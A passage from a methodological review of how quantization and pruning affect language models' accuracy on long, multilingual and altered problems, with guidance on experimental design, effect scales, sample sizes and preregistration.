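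In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) got the opposite result with some pruning methods. They compared six methods on five networks. Two conventional methods lowered accuracy on corrupted images, while four "lottery ticket" methods matched or improved on the unpruned networks. Lottery ticket methods are used to find a small part of a large network that performs well by itself. In one of them, engineers prune the network, return the remaining weights to their values from early in training, and train again.

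Neither unsuitable methods nor undersized networks, the explanations Diffenderfer and colleagues offer, fully account for the earlier failures. Liebenwein and colleagues repeated the whole original training schedule after each round of pruning, which closely resembles one of the four successful methods. Network size doesn't explain why WRN16-8 lost little of its capacity for pruning while VGG16, also a large network, lost much more. All these experiments also involved training or retraining the networks, which is usually too expensive to do with a finished language model.

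### Quantized language models on long inputs

*Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models and their quantized copies. In one test, ONERULER, a model must find a fact in a long text or recognize that it isn't there. The texts are in 26 languages and are about 8,000, 64,000 or 128,000 tokens long.

The researchers analysed the results in log-odds. A score of $p$ has log-odds of

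$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

so 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes about 1 and 88% becomes about 2. The table shows how much each quantization method lowered the log-odds of a correct answer. A negative loss means that the copy did better than the original.

| Method | Loss at 8,000 tokens | Loss at 128,000 tokens | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4-bit | −0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
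| BNB-nf4, 4-bit | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| FP8, 8-bit | −0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| GPTQ, 8-bit | 0.13 | −0.06 | −0.18 |

All three 4-bit methods did more harm on long texts than on short ones. A tester who used only short texts would have concluded that AWQ was harmless. FP8 also showed an extra loss, but only because it slightly outperformed the original on short texts and equalled it on long ones. An extra loss is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also publish the four scores behind it.

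The averages hide large differences between models. At the two longer lengths, Llama-3.1-70B lost 59 points with BNB-nf4, while Qwen2.5-72B gained 0.6. A loss that large in one of five models lowers the average by about 12 points, and the average loss in widely used languages other than English was 14. The statistical analysis assumes that a quantization method affects every model equally, so its narrow margins of error don't apply to a model outside those five.

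It is also unclear whether the long texts did harm because they were unfamiliar. Quantization generally hurt the Llama models more than Qwen2.5, even though Qwen2.5's default setting covers only 32,000 tokens and the researchers had to extend it. Mekala and colleagues suggest that rounding errors in how a model tracks word positions may accumulate over long texts.

The compressed models showed no significant extra loss on NoCha, which asks models to judge pairs of claims about whole novels. But the uncompressed models scored only about 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the compressed models had little room to do worse.

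### Other languages and altered problems

Mekala and colleagues report that quantization can lower accuracy by up to five times as many percentage points in other languages as in English. In log-odds, however, AWQ's effect was almost the same, with a drop of 0.176 in languages with few online resources, such as Swahili, and 0.171 in English. The original models were right 91% of the time in English and 65% in the other languages, so a similar drop in log-odds lowers accuracy by about 1.5 points in English and 4 points in the others. None of the methods showed a significant difference in log-odds between English and these languages, but the test had too few English questions to rule one out.

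Like pruning, many quantization methods use sample text. If that text is in English, the quantized copy may do worse in other languages because of the sample, not because those languages are rarer in training. In *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026), 3-bit quantization multiplied the perplexity of Qwen2.5-3B by 1.35 in English and 4.37 in Arabic, but the sample text was in English. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) reports that non-English or multilingual samples can give lower perplexity, and that GPTQ is more sensitive to the choice than AWQ.

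Scores from von Rad and colleagues fit that difference between methods. With GPTQ, Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.02 points on MMLU, which is in English, and 6.67 on a multilingual version with a different selection of questions. With AWQ, it lost 0.16 points on the English test and 1.80 on the multilingual one. When Wanda was used to prune half the weights, the model instead lost more on the English test (20.79 points) than on the multilingual one (15.32).

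*English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found that English sample text did not disproportionately harm Llama 3.3 70B's performance in other languages, and that samples in those languages did not significantly improve it. This study used a much larger model than the two perplexity studies and measured answers to questions rather than perplexity, so its findings don't directly conflict with theirs.

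There is less evidence on altered problems. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) tested compressed models on GSM-Plus, a set of altered school arithmetic problems. The 8-bit models did almost as well as the uncompressed ones, while two pruned models scored below 40% on some kinds of alteration. That alone doesn't show that alterations hurt pruned models more than uncompressed ones, because pruned models also do worse on unaltered arithmetic.

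Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, added 15 kinds of typing error and wording change to trivia questions. The accuracy of the 4-bit copies of LLaMA-3-8B stayed close to the original's. The paper claims that quantization makes models more robust, but the clearest gains are in how well a model's uncertainty distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Trivia questions test recall more than reasoning.

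*Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) combined compression with disturbance by adding random noise to the weights of quantized programming models. It reports that these models usually withstood the noise better than the originals, though one 2-billion-parameter model was an exception. The finding may not apply to a false line in the reasoning or a faulty search result, since these are very different from weight noise.

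### The combined design

A fuller test would include the original model and at least three compressed versions, for example one at 4 bits, one at 3 bits and one pruned. Each model would solve familiar and shifted problems, with and without a disturbance such as a false line in its reasoning. With three compressed versions, that makes 16 combinations, or cells. The table gives invented scores for eight of them.

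| Model | Run | Familiar problems | Shifted problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Undisturbed | 90% | 70% |
| Original | Disturbed | 86% | 62% |
| Compressed | Undisturbed | 84% | 52% |
| Compressed | Disturbed | 76% | 38% |

If $O$ and $C$ are the scores of the original and the compressed model, and $f$ and $s$ stand for familiar and shifted problems, then

$$\text{extra loss}=(C_f-C_s)-(O_f-O_s).$$

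In the undisturbed runs, this is (84 − 52) − (90 − 70) = 12 points. Statisticians call this kind of difference between differences an interaction.

Researchers can also increase the shift in stages to see where the extra loss begins. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) uses 50 GSM8K-style arithmetic problems and adds one to six clauses to each, such as another group of customers who each buy some DVDs. These problems would suit this design, although the paper doesn't test compressed models.

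However, each added clause adds a step. Suppose the original model gets 99% of steps right and the compressed model 97%, whether or not the problem is familiar. When a problem grows from five steps to ten, the original model falls from 95% to 90% and the compressed model from 86% to 74%. The compressed model loses about 7 points more, although neither model has become less reliable at any single step. Testers would therefore also need a shift that keeps the number of steps the same, such as new names or unusual wording.

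### One result on four scales

The invented scores support different conclusions depending on how one measures the loss.

| Measure of the loss under the shift | Original | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 32 |
| Log-odds | 1.35 | 1.58 |
| Retention | 78% | 62% |
| Growth in the failure rate | 3 times | 3 times |

The shift lowers the compressed model's accuracy by 12 percentage points more than the original's, but the extra loss is only about 0.23 in log-odds. The ratio of failure rates shows no extra loss, because the shift triples failures in both models, from 10% to 30% in the original and from 16% to 48% in the compressed one. Each calculation is correct, so a researcher who chose among them after seeing the results could report that compression had made the model much more fragile or no more fragile.

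Researchers should choose the scale before the test, based on the test's purpose. A company that wants to know how many more customers will get a wrong answer should use percentage points. Someone asking whether compression and the shift harm the model independently might prefer log-odds, where a fixed loss of ability doesn't look smaller just because the starting score is close to 100%.

The researchers could avoid this problem by adding a smaller, uncompressed model that also scores 84% on familiar problems. Because both models start from the same score, the one that falls further will be the same on every scale. If the smaller model also falls to about 52%, the compressed copy is no more fragile than its ordinary score suggests, but if the smaller model falls only to 65%, the copy is more fragile.

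### How many problems the test needs

An extra loss combines the uncertainty of four scores. If each score comes from a separate set of $n$ problems, its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{O_f(1-O_f)+O_s(1-O_s)+C_f(1-C_f)+C_s(1-C_s)}{n}}.$$

For the invented scores, the numerator is 0.684. With 500 problems per cell, the standard error is about 3.7 points, and the 95% interval for the extra loss is about 5 to 19 points. With 30 problems per cell, as in one year's AIME papers, the standard error is about 15 points, which is larger than the extra loss.

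With 500 problems per cell, the same answers give clear evidence of an extra loss in percentage points but almost none in log-odds. The extra loss in log-odds is 0.23, with a standard error of about 0.23, so it could easily be zero.

Using the same problems for both models reduces the uncertainty, because a problem that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Suppose the answers overlap as follows:

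| Problems | Both right | Only original right | Only compressed right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 82% | 8% | 2% | 8% |
| Shifted | 48% | 22% | 4% | 26% |

The scores are the same as before, but now only the problems on which the models disagree contribute to the uncertainty. The standard error falls from 3.7 to about 2.5 points with 500 problems, and from 15 to about 10 with 30. If each shifted problem is an altered version of a familiar one, researchers can calculate an extra loss for each pair, which may reduce the error further. But versions of the same problem aren't independent, so 50 templates with six variants each provide less information than 300 separate problems.

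Small effects require very large tests. A test has an 80% chance of detecting an extra loss at the usual 5% threshold when the loss is about 2.8 times its standard error. Detecting an extra loss of 12 points therefore takes about 370 problems per cell, or 180 if both models are given the same problems and have the overlap above. Detecting an extra loss of 3 points, the largest in the ResNet20 experiment, takes about 6,000 problems per cell, or 2,800 if the models share problems with that overlap.

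It is harder still to tell whether a disturbance makes the extra loss worse. In the invented scores, the extra loss is 12 points without the disturbance and 14 with it. With 500 separate problems in each of the eight cells, that 2-point difference would have a standard error of about 5.4 points, so a test of that size could detect only a much larger difference.

When a model chooses its tokens at random, running each problem several times keeps a lucky result from being mistaken for an effect of compression, but it doesn't replace testing the model on more problems.

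### Problems the original can solve

If a model can't solve the undisturbed version of a problem, its failure on the disturbed version reveals little. Researchers therefore often keep only problems that the original, uncompressed model can solve, but this can bias its comparison with the compressed model. Suppose both models have an 80% chance of solving every problem. If researchers keep the problems that the original solved on one run and count that run as its score, the original gets 100% and the compressed model about 80%, a gap caused entirely by the selection. To avoid this, researchers should select problems on some runs and measure both models on new runs.

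Li and colleagues selected problems in this way when they broke down quantization errors by difficulty, counting only those that the original model had solved and the quantized copy had failed. They found slight damage at the two easiest levels of MATH and much more at the other three. Their count leaves out problems that only the quantized copy solved. For the familiar problems above, it would give a loss of 8 points when the true difference is 6.

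Requiring every model to solve each problem causes the opposite error, because it discards many of the problems that compression made unsolvable. Either rule also removes the hardest problems, where compression often does the most harm, so the conclusions apply only to problems the models can solve. A full report would give results for all the problems as well as the selected ones.

von Recum and colleagues took another precaution in choosing problems. The 20 most common answers made up 52.78% of the answers in their mathematics set, so a model could sometimes have succeeded by guessing a frequent number. They therefore kept at most 20 problems with any one answer.

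### Comparable versions and harmless edits

Matching compression methods by how much damage they do keeps researchers from blaming a method for the effects of stronger compression. They could adjust the pruning until the pruned copy also scores 84% on familiar problems, then compare the two copies on shifted ones. Kennedy and Kennedy matched truncated and pruned models by perplexity, though only roughly. If the methods use sample text, researchers should use the same text for all of them and keep the test problems out of it.

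The original model must also pass the check used on the compressed copies. Kennedy and Kennedy required it to reproduce enough of the correct procedure without inventing steps, and would have declared the run uninformative if it had failed. Without this rule, a confusing prompt could make every version fail, and the researchers might conclude that compression had done no harm.

Tests that disturb a model's reasoning need a control run with a harmless edit at the same point. If accuracy falls as much after a correct line written by another model as after a false line, the interruption caused the drop, rather than the false content. The control run should also be compared with a run on unaltered reasoning, because some models that von Recum and colleagues tested did worse even after a paraphrase.

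The researchers also have to decide whether each model continues from a disturbed version of its own reasoning or both continue from the same disturbed text. Using each model's own reasoning is closer to ordinary use, but the compressed model may start from worse reasoning. If both start from the same text, any difference comes from how they respond to it. Running both versions would separate that difference from the effect of the starting text.

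### Scoring and software

Testers should score steps and answers separately, because a model can reach the right answer through wrong steps, as happened in DataAlchemy. After planting an error, they should record whether the model corrected it, followed it or ignored it. They should also measure success on the whole task, because the pruned maze solver labelled most cells correctly but solved no mazes.

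Every version of the model should run in the same harness, because changing the harness alone can greatly change a score, as ARC-AGI-3 showed. The output limit should also be the same, but that doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Quantized models often reason for longer, and shifted problems may also take more reasoning. A tight limit would then cut off the compressed model most often on the shifted problems, causing an extra loss in score unrelated to its ability to solve them. Testers can detect this by counting unfinished runs separately and repeating part of the test with a higher limit. They shouldn't discard unfinished runs, because that would hide one of the main ways compressed models fail.

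### Decisions to record in advance

Before the first run, researchers should register the scale, the main comparison, the compression settings, the rules for excluding runs and the results they expect. This prevents them from choosing the most striking result afterwards. With three compressed versions, three kinds of shift and two kinds of run, there are 18 extra losses. Even if compression had no effect on fragility, on average about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

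Compression settings belong on the list because researchers may be tempted to adjust a method that does badly. Mekala and colleagues noticed that the standard 8-bit GPTQ settings reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B, so they used a modified version that restored it. They disclose the change, which another group had already used to solve the same problem. But their result for that model is for the modified version, and a user who applies the standard settings could lose more accuracy.

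The registered predictions should also distinguish the two rival expectations about reasoning. If reasoning is a pattern tied to the training data, even mild compression should cause an extra loss that grows as problems become less familiar. If it is a reusable procedure, the extra loss should stay close to zero under mild compression, provided the shifted problems need the same procedure and number of steps.
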